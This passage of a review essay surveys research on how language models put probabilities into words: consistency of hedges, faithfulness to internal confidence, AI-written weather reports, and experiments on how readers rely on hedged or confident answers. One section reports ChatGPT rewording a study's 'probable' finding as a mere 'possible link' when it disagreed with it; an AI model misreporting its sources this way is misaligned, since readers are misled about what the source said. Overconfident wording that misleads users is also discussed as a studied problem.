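Four of the 19 models had errors above 25 points. Mistral-7B's final numbers had no statistically significant relationship to the first ones. In a test that shuffled its answers thousands of times, about 10% of the shuffled versions did at least as well as the real ones. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same company. GPT-5 had an average error of 4.6 points, compared with 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano.

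The formula gives an average error of 25/5 = 5 points for a scale of five evenly spaced phrases used perfectly, the same as GPT-5.4's. Even a strong model that can use any phrase therefore loses about as much information as a very short official table would, while repeating the original number would lose none.

The minimum is less informative for erratic models, because inconsistent answers increase k, which makes the minimum look lower. Gemma 4 8B returned 20 different numbers, more than GPT-5.5, but this doesn't mean it had a richer vocabulary. Given the same number five times, it typically produced about three different phrases, whereas GPT-5.4 nearly always produced the same one.

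A low round-trip error shows only that a model converts between numbers and words consistently. If a model converted 30% to "likely" and "likely" back to 30%, its error would be zero, but most readers would take "likely" to mean more than 70%. The test can rule out models that use probability words inconsistently, but only people's answers can show whether they understand the forecast as intended.

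### When the model already has an opinion

Most of these tests used words on their own or events that a model couldn't know anything about. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model does know something about the event. They first showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable the speaker thought the event was. The sentences used 14 uncertainty expressions and described things nobody could check, such as whether someone's boss had two pets.

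Ten models answered the same questions as people, and seven of them agreed with the group better than individual people did. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen person would give the same answer. It averaged 17.6% for individuals and 25.4% for Google's Gemini, and the highest possible score was 27.6%. Always giving the most popular answer produces a higher score than answering from a personal view of what "likely" means, so Gemini's score doesn't mean that it understood the words better than people do.

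The researchers then used general-knowledge statements that were clearly true or false. The question was still about the speaker's opinion, so the truth of the statement should have made little difference, though it might make some because a speaker is more likely to have heard of a true fact than a false one. People's answers changed only slightly, but across the six best models, the average answer was 7 points lower when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points.

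A test with 400 more statements, taken from school science questions, gave similar results. Nine of the ten models gave significantly higher numbers for true statements than for false ones, by 6 to 17 points.

The same problem can affect a model's writing. In June 2024, the researchers gave ChatGPT nearly identical descriptions of two studies and asked for headlines. In one, scientists thought it "probable" that human activities were the main driver of climate change, and ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" this. In the other, scientists thought it "probable" that early vaccination increased the chances of autism, and ChatGPT wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible link".

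ChatGPT misreported what the scientists in the example thought when it toned down the second headline, though many people would be glad of the change. A reader couldn't tell that the doubt came from ChatGPT. It would be better to report the claim accurately and then disagree with it: "The scientists think a link is probable, but other research has found none." This would also protect people whose forecasts are right when the model is wrong.

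These models are now old. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested many newer ones, but it used probability words without any statement attached, so its results can't show whether the problem remains. The best recent evidence is indirect. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, GPT-5.4 used almost the same likelihood phrases for cancer as for restaurants, but it was given numbers and there was no reason to doubt them. A harder test would give a model a forecast that contradicts what it learned in training.

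### Weather reports written by computers

Weather forecasts suit automatic writing because the data are numbers and the public wants sentences. *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information* (Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser, 2016) tested two rule-based programs that predate modern language models. One used a table of phrases based on advice from the World Meteorological Organization. For sunny intervals with a 30% chance of rain, it wrote "Sunny intervals with rain being possible - less likely than not". The other imitated television forecasters and wrote "Mainly dry with sunny spells".

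The second forecast omits rain, which could be expensive for the house painter who should postpone a job whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. At 30%, going ahead has an expected loss of $300, compared with $100 for waiting.

To see how such texts affect decisions, the researchers had 442 people play a version of the Met Office's ice-cream game. Players won or lost money depending on where they sent the seller and how confident they were. Those who saw only graphs averaged 81 points, those who saw only text 101, and those who saw both 118. Most of the improvement came from women, while men did about equally well with every format.

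There was no significant difference between the two kinds of text. Leaving out the chance of rain may have done little harm in this game, perhaps because players often needed to know only which of two places was more likely to be dry. The result is weak evidence that the omission is harmless elsewhere, since people like the painter have to compare the chance with their own threshold.

Uncertainty can be lost before a language model starts writing. *The Promising Potential of Vision Language Models* (Steele, Monti and colleagues, 2025) describes a Met Office prototype that writes the Shipping Forecast, a bulletin for the seas around Britain. The data included a range of possible wind speeds, but the researchers gave the model only the middle value, "for simplicity". Suppose 30 of 50 simulations predict a Force 6 wind and 20 predict a Force 8 gale. The middle value is Force 6, so the model's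 input would omit the 40% chance of a gale.

A second version received a low and a high value from the range, so its input might have reflected the gale. The researchers scored both versions by how many words matched the bulletins that human forecasters had written. The second version scored 62% and the first 52%, but the second also used a different model and kind of input. Word matching doesn't measure whether sailors would have understood the risk.

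*Hierarchical AI-Meteorologist* (Sukhorukov, Zakharov et al., 2025) describes a system that turns forecast tables into longer reports. The tables listed amounts of rain but not the chance of rain, so the model had no probabilities to pass on. Its report on a five-day forecast for Da Nang, Vietnam, used the past tense, "with over 130 mm recorded" on one day, which presented a prediction as a measurement. The amount matched the table, and the researchers, who checked whether the text agreed with the tables, presented this report as a success.

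Singh, Luitel and colleagues (*AFDBench*, 2026) trained a small model to write the technical discussions that American forecasters publish. The data included information about uncertainty, in the form of the spread among simulations. Training raised the model's score for professional style from 0.32 to 0.62 and its score for faithfulness to the data from 0.88 to 0.94.

Neither score depends on how the text describes uncertainty. The style score counts technical terms such as "trough" and "ridge". The faithfulness score measures whether the text includes a number close to the forecast temperature, the right wind direction and the right type of air pressure. A discussion could call a 30% chance of rain "certain" and still get full marks. A forecaster would probably spot such a mistake immediately, but the researchers acknowledge that no forecasters judged the texts.

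Weather data could also include an explicit measure of second-order uncertainty. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (Lawson, 2026) develops a way to evaluate forecasts that include this measure. These forecasts score each outcome from 0 to 1 for how compatible it is with the evidence, and the scores don't have to add up to 1. If the highest score is only 0.75, the 0.25 gap between it and 1 measures the forecasting system's ignorance.

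Giving a language model this figure along with the forecast would at least preserve the second-order uncertainty until the writing started. It might still be lost in the wording, since giving models the concentration k didn't help them choose better certainty phrases. The model would probably need instructions for putting the figure into words, or it could report the figure with an explanation.

*Possible or Definite?* (2026) tests more directly whether uncertainty survives when three language models rewrite clinical notes, for instance in plain language for patients. It first checks whether each uncertain diagnosis is still in the text, then whether it is as uncertain as before. A separate measure catches added hedging, so a model can't do well by making everything sound doubtful. The paper runs the models with and without an instruction to preserve uncertain statements, to test whether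 the instruction is enough.

Researchers could run a similar test on weather reports by having a model write them from data that differ only in the chance of rain (20%, 50% or 80%), then asking readers of each report to estimate that chance. If the estimates barely changed, the reports would not be conveying the forecast probability.

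## Whether a model's wording matches its own confidence

When the model is the forecaster, researchers have to find out how confident it is before they can judge whether its wording matches.

### Models as forecasters

The best models now forecast about as well as skilled people, at least on the kinds of question used in forecasting contests. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. As a team, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. But professionals took the top four individual places, and a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points.

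The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from another contest. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has checked whether the leading systems in that contest make their own forecasts or copy market prices. The objection is reasonable, even though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by people.

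A model's forecast also has second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the probability itself. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to estimate both the probability and this uncertainty. The small model takes a question and another model's forecast and produces a distribution over possible probabilities. The distribution's mean is the corrected forecast, and its spread measures the second-order uncertainty. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are 7 and 20 percentage points.

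The small model couldn't learn this difference from outcomes alone, because a yes-or-no result gives both curves the same score. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained it on how much human forecasts varied. The resulting spread predicted forecasting errors better than models' stated confidence did. However, the spread is an outside estimate, since the small model has no access to the forecaster's internal workings.

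### Three ways to measure internal confidence

Most tests of wording use factual questions instead of forecasts. Researchers have three main ways to measure a model's internal confidence in an answer.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence using its output probabilities. When a model writes, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). On a multiple-choice question, researchers take the probabilities of the option letters and rescale them to add up to 1. If A gets 0.45 and the other options get 0.15 in total, the model's confidence in A is 0.45/0.60, or 75%.

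Researchers can also ask a language model the same question repeatedly and count how often its answers agree. Or they can train a probe, a simple statistical model that uses the language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict whether its answer will be correct.

These measures can disagree even when each is calculated correctly. Suppose a model is asked ten times who wrote an essay. It answers "Mark Twain" four times, "Samuel Clemens" four times and another name twice. The output probability of "Mark Twain" might be 40%, but 80% of the answers agree because Twain and Clemens were the same person. A probe might give 55% because the model often got similar questions wrong.

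Each measure also has a weakness. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in ten samples out of ten. Output probabilities become hard to interpret after a long calculation, because once the model has written that the total is 42, it is almost certain to give "42" as its final answer. A probe may detect only that a question looks difficult.

### Faithful wording and calibrated wording

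Wording is faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence, and calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with an internal confidence of 90% and writes "I'm 90% sure" each time. Its wording is faithful, but if only 50 answers are correct, the wording is badly calibrated.

Suppose a model is internally 90% confident in its answers to 50 questions and 30% confident in its answers to 50 others, and gets 45 of the first group and 15 of the second right. If it writes "I'm 60% sure" every time, its wording is perfectly calibrated, because 60 of the 100 answers are correct. But 60% is 30 points away from its internal confidence on every question, and a user can't tell which answers need checking. Stating its internal confidence instead would improve the average Brier score from 0.24 to 0.15.

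Faithfulness helps the user here because the internal confidence is accurate. In the first example, faithful wording only passes on the model's overconfidence.

### Whether hedges have stable meanings

A model's "perhaps" could be useful even if it doesn't mean what people mean by it, as long as the model uses it consistently. Liu and Cohan tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026) with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They told the models to use at most one uncertainty marker (such as "I think" or "it is likely") per sentence when unsure. They measured internal confidence in each sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many didn't contradict it. They defined a marker's value as the average confidence of the sentences containing it, and treated the absence of a marker as its own marker.

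A marker's value differed from the model's actual confidence by 8 to 16 points on average on new questions from the same set, and by 12 to 29 points on a different set. For GPT-5, the difference rose from 11 points to 26, so a user who had learned how much confidence its "probably" expressed in one subject could be badly misled in another.

Each model's marker values were also close together, with a standard deviation between 8% and 29% of their average. GPT-5's was 16%, or about 13 points if the average were 80%. People's readings of the phrases in Kucharski's quiz were much further apart, though the quiz included phrases such as "almost no chance", which a model would rarely use about its own answer.

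The order of the markers looked more stable, but much of that stability came from plain statements. With them included, the average rank correlation between sets of questions was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models, where 1 means an identical order. Without them, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it barely changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. With most models, then, readers can learn something from the presence of a hedge but little from which hedge the model chose.

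### Learning what each marker is worth

Duan and colleagues developed a method, VOCAL, that learns the value of each marker from a model's past answers. They ask the model questions with known answers and record which markers it uses and whether it is right. Each marker i gets a value cᵢ between 0 and 1, and an answer with several markers gets their average, c. The method then chooses the values that minimise the average of

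−z log(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − c)

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every answer contains one marker, the best value is simply the share of answers with that marker that were correct. A marker that appears in ten answers, seven of them right, gets 0.7. VOCAL therefore makes the markers calibrated, and doesn't test whether they are faithful.

Some markers are too rare for this to work well, so the method adds a penalty when similar phrases have different values:

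γ Σ Wᵢⱼ(cᵢ − cⱼ)²

Wᵢⱼ is the similarity between two phrases, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. By default, the similarity depends on the three-character sequences the phrases share. This seems a poor choice because "likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct sequences, so the penalty pulls their values together even though they are opposites.

Duan and colleagues tested VOCAL on seven models and six sets of questions, using 300 training questions from each set. They measured AUROC, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. With values taken from studies of people, GPT-4o's markers scored 0.41 on school mathematics problems, and VOCAL raised this to about 0.6. VOCAL also beat two measures based on the output probabilities of a single answer in five of six comparisons, and it often did about as well as methods that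 need several answers.

The fitted values for GPT-4o on science questions were very different from people's.

| Phrase | People's average reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

The method can give a marker a value near zero if it appeared in only a few answers and they were all wrong, so a near-zero value for "likely" doesn't show that GPT-4o uses the word to mean "impossible". Liu and Cohan's results suggest that the values would change with the subject, so anyone using such a table should fit it to the questions they ask.

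### Hesitation in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, and users may take the tone of this text as a sign of how sure the model is. In June, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested seven models, including versions without reasoning training for comparison, on difficult questions in mathematics, science, law and other subjects. Another model rated how decisive each step of the reasoning sounded, D, from 0 to 1. The researchers compared this with internal confidence, C:

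faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|

They measured C in three ways. The first used token probabilities, and the second combined them with activations and the confidence of earlier steps. For the third, the model continued its reasoning ten times from the same point, and C was the share of continuations consistent with the original step.

Scores were generally between 0.64 and 0.78, which the researchers call moderate. That may be generous, because a model whose internal confidence was spread evenly from 0 to 1 would score 0.75 if its wording always conveyed 0.5, regardless of its confidence.

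The correlation between wording and confidence is more informative, but it depended heavily on how confidence was measured. Across whole chains of reasoning, it was 0.63 for token probabilities and only 0.10 for repeated continuations. The correlation may be higher for token probabilities because they partly reflect word choice, which the decisiveness rating also measures.

Even faithful reasoning could be badly calibrated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 6% of the answers right. Its average decisiveness was 0.68, and its average internal confidence was between 0.65 and 0.73 across the three measures. Comparing these figures with its accuracy is a little unfair, because they describe individual steps and one bad step can ruin an otherwise sound chain of reasoning. Still, a user who judged the answers by their tone would have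 trusted far too many of them.

Reasoning training can also make a model sound less sure without lowering its internal confidence. In a comparison between a Qwen model and a version trained on another model's reasoning, decisiveness on graduate-level questions fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while internal confidence, measured from activations, went from 0.91 to 0.93. The trained version wrote more self-questioning and corrections, probably because it had learned this style from its training text. Prompting reasoning models for more faithful wording barely changed their average faithfulness.

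### Hedges and percentages across languages

Asking a model for a percentage instead of a hedge may not give a better measure of its confidence. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested 23 versions of open models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. They converted hedges into probabilities using native speakers' readings of similar phrases. Output probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten answers, then hedges, then stated percentages. Models sometimes expressed less than 25% confidence in their chosen answer, which is inconsistent because the most probable of four options must have at least a 25% chance.

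Having to hedge also made the models' internal confidence, measured by their output probabilities, less well calibrated. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers given with similar confidence. It was 0.11 when the model only chose an option and 0.28 when it also expressed its confidence in words.

When a smaller group of models answered questions without multiple-choice options, hedges were a slightly better guide to accuracy than output probabilities. Neither was much use, with calibration errors of 0.49 for hedges and 0.54 for output probabilities.

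Results for more capable models are less discouraging about percentages. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested GPT-5 mini on a set of general-knowledge questions. Its calibration error was 0.21 when it was told to hedge if unsure and 0.32 when it stated percentages. But the percentages were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.60 for hedging. That may matter more to someone with records of past answers, who can use them to correct percentages that are consistently too high but can't recover a distinction the model never expressed.

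How confident a model seems to readers also varies by language. Terranova and colleagues asked seven to ten people per language how confident a model seemed in 80 answers. On average, English speakers gave a range of 39–61%, Italian speakers 47–69% and Japanese speakers 34–60%. The differences may come partly from the phrases used in each language. Models were also better calibrated in English than in every other language except French, where the difference was not significant. Checking a model's hedges in English therefore isn't enough to show that they work in other languages.

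### Signals that stated confidence ignores

The form of an answer can determine whether a model expresses doubt at all. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, August 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on simple puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue one. The right answer is that it might be.

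On puzzles like this, the model was wrongly certain 14% of the time when it completed a sentence, and 27% of the time when it could answer "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave a 5 in 80% of cases. Some of these ratings may be due to a confusing prompt, which asked for confidence in an answer without asking for the answer.

The researchers then looked for features, patterns of activity inside the network, that led the model to write words such as "might". Suppressing 20 of these uncertainty features eliminated its correct expressions of uncertainty. Suppressing 20 features associated with certainty had no such effect on its certain answers, which suggests that certainty is the model's default. Tripling the activity of the uncertainty features corrected about 94% of the wrongly certain sentences and 30 of the 82 answers that should have been "I don't know",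 but only one of the 241 wrong ratings. In this model, the uncertainty features had almost no influence on its numerical ratings.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, March 2026) reports a similar separation in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Miao and Ungar had each model answer every question 50 times and trained a probe to predict how often it would be right. The probe used only the activations at the end of the question, before the model started to answer. In one Qwen model, its predictions correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence.

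Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. The similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence was below 0.04, so the activity that best predicted a correct answer was almost unrelated to the activity that best predicted a confident statement.

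With another method of finding the two directions, the similarity reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it was also told to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". But the model was told to give its rating before the solution, so the written reasoning can't have caused the change, though preparing to solve the problem might have.

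They also used the confidence direction to steer the models. Adding the direction to a Mistral model's activations raised the model's average stated confidence on mathematics problems, and subtracting it lowered the average, over a range from 23% to 99%. For each question, the researchers steered the model towards stating the number the accuracy probe predicted.

| Model | Calibration error before steering, in points | After steering |
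|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

Miao and Ungar show that these models' activations contain useful information about accuracy, and conclude that the models have the information they need but fail to express it. But the researchers trained the probe to interpret this information using thousands of answers they had marked right or wrong, and the model may be unable to use it unaided. Since the probe's only input is the question, it may also be measuring the question's difficulty rather than doubt about a particular answer. A developer who has such a probe could show its estimate beside the answer without steering the model.

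### Probabilities and their written reasons

People often ask a model for a probability and an explanation together. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), for example, publishes AI systems' forecasts alongside their reasoning. The number and the explanation could easily conflict. A model might give a merger a 30% chance, then write three paragraphs on why the companies want it and one sentence about the regulator who could block it. Someone who remembers the explanation better than the number might think the merger will probably happen.

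None of the studies in this section directly tests whether a model's probability agrees with its written rationale. Gani and colleagues come closest, but they compared the tone of the reasoning with the model's internal confidence, not with its stated forecast.

A mismatch is especially likely when a system combines several forecasts, a common way to improve accuracy. If three runs of a model give 20%, 30% and 70%, the system might publish the average, 40%. A rationale from any one run would then explain a different number from the one published.

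Researchers could test whether a model's wording matches its confidence by removing the probability, and any other statement of the odds, from each rationale and asking readers to estimate the forecast. If readers gave an average estimate of 60% for rationales written for 30% forecasts, the rationales would be misleading even though the numbers were right.

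## How wording changes what readers believe and do

A reader who takes "I think" to mean about 60% confidence still has to decide whether to use the answer or check it. Most experiments on such decisions test how people respond to a model's statements of its own confidence, not to forecasts it relays.

### Relying on an answer or looking it up

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked Americans to imagine that an AI agent called Marvin was helping them with trivia. The questions were about little-known capitals, such as Palau's, so participants had to judge Marvin's answers mainly by their wording. In one experiment, 25 people saw only the start of each answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look it up later.

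Readers looked up about 90% of the hedged answers. They relied nearly 90% of the time on both answers with strengtheners, such as "I'm certain it's", and plain statements. A model that never mentions its confidence may therefore sound about as sure as one that claims to be certain.

Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds each, with full answers and feedback. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one cost a point, and looking it up earned nothing. If an answer has a probability p of being right, relying on it earns an average of

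p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so it pays to rely on any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so participants could score well only by using the wording to tell the answers apart.

For one group, strengtheners always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, and participants chose correctly 97% of the time. A second group saw five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds, after which the wording was accurate. They chose correctly in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones. The last group instead saw five right answers with hedges in the early rounds. They chose correctly in 66% of those rounds and 98% of the later ones.

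Zhou and colleagues say that the group given overconfident answers relied too much on Marvin, because early on it accepted 81% of the strengthened answers when only 66% were right. But these participants responded sensibly to misleading wording, since they couldn't tell which answers were wrong. Relying on all of them would have earned 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32 points per answer, and looking them all up would have earned nothing.

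The lasting damage is better evidence of harm. Participants who had seen a third of Marvin's confident answers turn out wrong had good reason to doubt the rest, and probably kept looking up answers that were now right. They also relied on 9% of hedged answers, compared with 3% when there were no overconfident errors, perhaps because the hedges had lost some of their meaning too.

With 25 people per group, the percentages are rough. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, but some of those removed may have been confused by the wording. The phrases came from models available in 2023, and people have had much more practice with chatbots since then. Looking up an answer carried no penalty in this game, whereas in real life it takes time.

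### Later studies and real conversations

A later study, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), used a similar task and found less reliance on confident wording. It recruited 45 bilingual people for each of German, French and Japanese, and tested them in that language and in English. Participants relied on 66% of strengtheners in English, 62% in German, 55% in French and 79% in Japanese. As in the earlier study, they relied on plain statements at least as readily as on strengtheners.

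Bilingual speakers were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, but GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese when researchers asked it to express its confidence. A correct translation of "I think" may therefore affect readers differently from the original.

Rathi and colleagues estimate how often a confident answer would mislead someone by multiplying how often people rely on answers with strengtheners by how often those answers are wrong. For GPT-4o, this is 66% × 11%, or about 7%, in English and 79% × 15%, or about 12%, in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people are as likely to rely on wrong answers as on right ones, which is plausible only when they know little about the subject.

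Outside experiments, hedges seem to have little effect on what people type next. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. Each reply was classed as accepting the answer, checking it (for example, by asking for a source) or challenging it. When an answer contained uncertain wording, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high, after allowing for factors such as topic and answer length. At that rate, 10 checks for every 70 acceptances would become about 11. The ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high.

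These figures may understate the effect, because the records don't show whether someone left the chat to search the web. They also can't establish cause, since chatbots may hedge more on questions that people would check anyway. Still, the measured effect is much smaller than in the quiz, where a hedge changed most people's decisions. People taking the quiz had almost no other information, while a user with a real question can also consider the explanation and the stakes.

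### Longer explanations and greater confidence

A longer explanation can make an answer more convincing without helping readers judge whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right.

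Participants who read the models' usual explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59–0.60, compared with 0.75–0.78 for the models' output probabilities and 0.5 for guessing. The output probabilities therefore contained useful information that the explanations didn't convey.

The researchers then varied the stated confidence ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of the answer. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest answers gave only the choice and the confidence, in about nine words. Participants responded to the stated confidence as intended, but they also trusted longer explanations more. The extra text didn't improve their judgement. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

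Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence seemed to help people judge its answers. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by keeping only the judgements in which the stated confidence happened to fit the model's output probability. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But no participant received matched wording throughout, so the study doesn't show how people would respond once they learned they could trust it.

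Better estimates didn't lead to better answers on the multiple-choice questions. When participants rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time and the model's 39%. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. A warning is more useful to someone who can ask an expert, search for the answer or delay the decision.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

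Hedges differ in whose uncertainty they express. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems..." with impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems...". In the study, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them had help from a fictional AI search engine, which gave wrong answers to four of the questions. Two groups saw hedges on a random half of its answers. Participants could follow links or search the web.

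| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers | Willingness to use the AI, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | |

First-person hedges significantly improved accuracy compared with no hedges, while the smaller improvement from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two hedged groups, so the evidence is weak for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that first-person hedges have stronger effects.

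People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 85% of the AI's unhedged answers and 71% of its hedged ones, while people who saw first-person hedges agreed with 79% and 73%. First-person hedges may have made people more cautious about the whole system, including the answers it didn't hedge. When the AI was wrong but didn't hedge, the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% for both the impersonal group and the group that never saw hedges.

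Hedging also has a cost when the AI is right. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when the AI was right. If w is the chance that the AI is wrong, a hedge helps on average when

15.2w > 11.7(1 − w)

which means when w is above about 43%. The same calculation for first-person hedges gives 26%. These thresholds are rough, since they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions. But they show why a disclaimer on every answer is a poor substitute for selective hedging. If a model is right 90% of the time and puts an impersonal hedge on everything, these estimates imply that its users' accuracy would fall by about 9 points.

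### What admitting uncertainty costs in trust

First-person hedges made people in this experiment less willing to use the AI, though their ratings of its competence and honesty barely changed. Impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness to use it. Participants' comments may explain the difference. In the first-person group, 21% blamed the uncertainty on the AI's limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a difficult question.

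A developer might therefore prefer impersonal hedges, but these can mislead readers. If historians know the date of a battle but a model can't reliably give it, "it's not clear when the battle took place" wrongly suggests that nobody knows. "I'm not sure of the date" is accurate and gives the reader a good reason to look it up.

Scientists and officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) reviewed the limited research and found that admitting uncertainty doesn't necessarily put audiences off. The effect depends on the reader and on how the writer expresses the uncertainty.

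A later paper by four of the review's authors, *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), compares numerical ranges with verbal caveats in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants saw a figure with a range around it, while others read that there was some uncertainty about the figure. People noticed the uncertainty in both cases, but it lowered their trust only slightly, and mostly when it was in words.

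A range may reduce readers' trust less than a phrase like "some uncertainty" because it shows how far off the figure could be, while the vague phrase leaves them to guess. If so, "30%, with most estimates between 20% and 40%" should be better than "30%, although this is uncertain". The experiments tested figures about the present, such as unemployment, so applying their results to forecasts is an extrapolation.

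If a claim proves wrong, leaving out its uncertainty can reduce trust far more than stating it would have. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and after the invasion inspectors found no active weapons. An official inquiry concluded that nobody had deliberately distorted the intelligence. But the dossier had left out, or not made clear enough, the original assessments' warnings about the limits of the intelligence. Van der Bles and colleagues recount that the missing warnings had a large effect on public and government opinion.

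### When an unlikely event happens

Some events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance will happen, and some people will then think the forecaster was wrong.

In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (2019), Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested how the wording of a prediction affects the communicator's credibility when an unlikely outcome happens. They gave people a prediction in words ("unlikely"), numbers (such as 20%) or both, and then said that the outcome had happened. The communicator lost the least credibility when the prediction was purely numerical, whether a single figure or a range. One reason may be that people often use "unlikely" for outcomes they don't expect to see at all, as Teigen's battery and sea-level studies showed. A figure of 20% makes it clearer that the event could happen.

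Losing some trust after a surprise is reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good or bad. When the good forecaster says 20%, the event happens 20% of the time, but when the bad one says 20%, it happens 50% of the time. If the event occurs, the chance that the forecaster is good falls from 50% to

0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

If the reader sees ten such forecasts and two of the events happen, that chance rises to about 87%. Publishing a record of past forecasts therefore gives readers a much better basis for trust than explaining away each surprise.

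A warning of low confidence may not protect a chatbot's reputation either. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users, who expected to forgive a wrong answer more easily if the chatbot had shown low confidence. One said of a confident error, "I'll be very mad." But in their experiment with 5,151 people, showing the chatbot's confidence through labels, percentages or wording had only small effects on trust and perceived accuracy, and those effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. However, participants were reacting to a single answer, and the quiz with Marvin suggests that repeated confident errors do more damage.

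Forecasters can also protect their reputations through their choice of words. Judging by Teigen's study of oil-price forecasts, someone who writes "there is a small chance" instead of "unlikely" might look wiser if the event happens, even though the forecast is no better.

### A misleading paragraph with no false sentences

A writer can report a forecast correctly and still mislead readers with the rest of the paragraph. Suppose a flood service gives a river a 30% chance of overtopping the wall in an imaginary town, and a language model writes:

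> There is a 30% chance that the river will overtop the flood wall in Millbrook this weekend. Brown water would pour down Station Road, fill basements and perhaps cut off the primary school, as it did in 2007, when firefighters carried children out in boats. Saturday's rain may be heavy, and the ground, which already appears saturated, might not absorb it. Shops could suffer serious damage.

Every sentence could be true, but the number appears only once, and everything after it describes a flood or reasons to expect one. The paragraph never mentions that the river is more likely to stay behind the wall.

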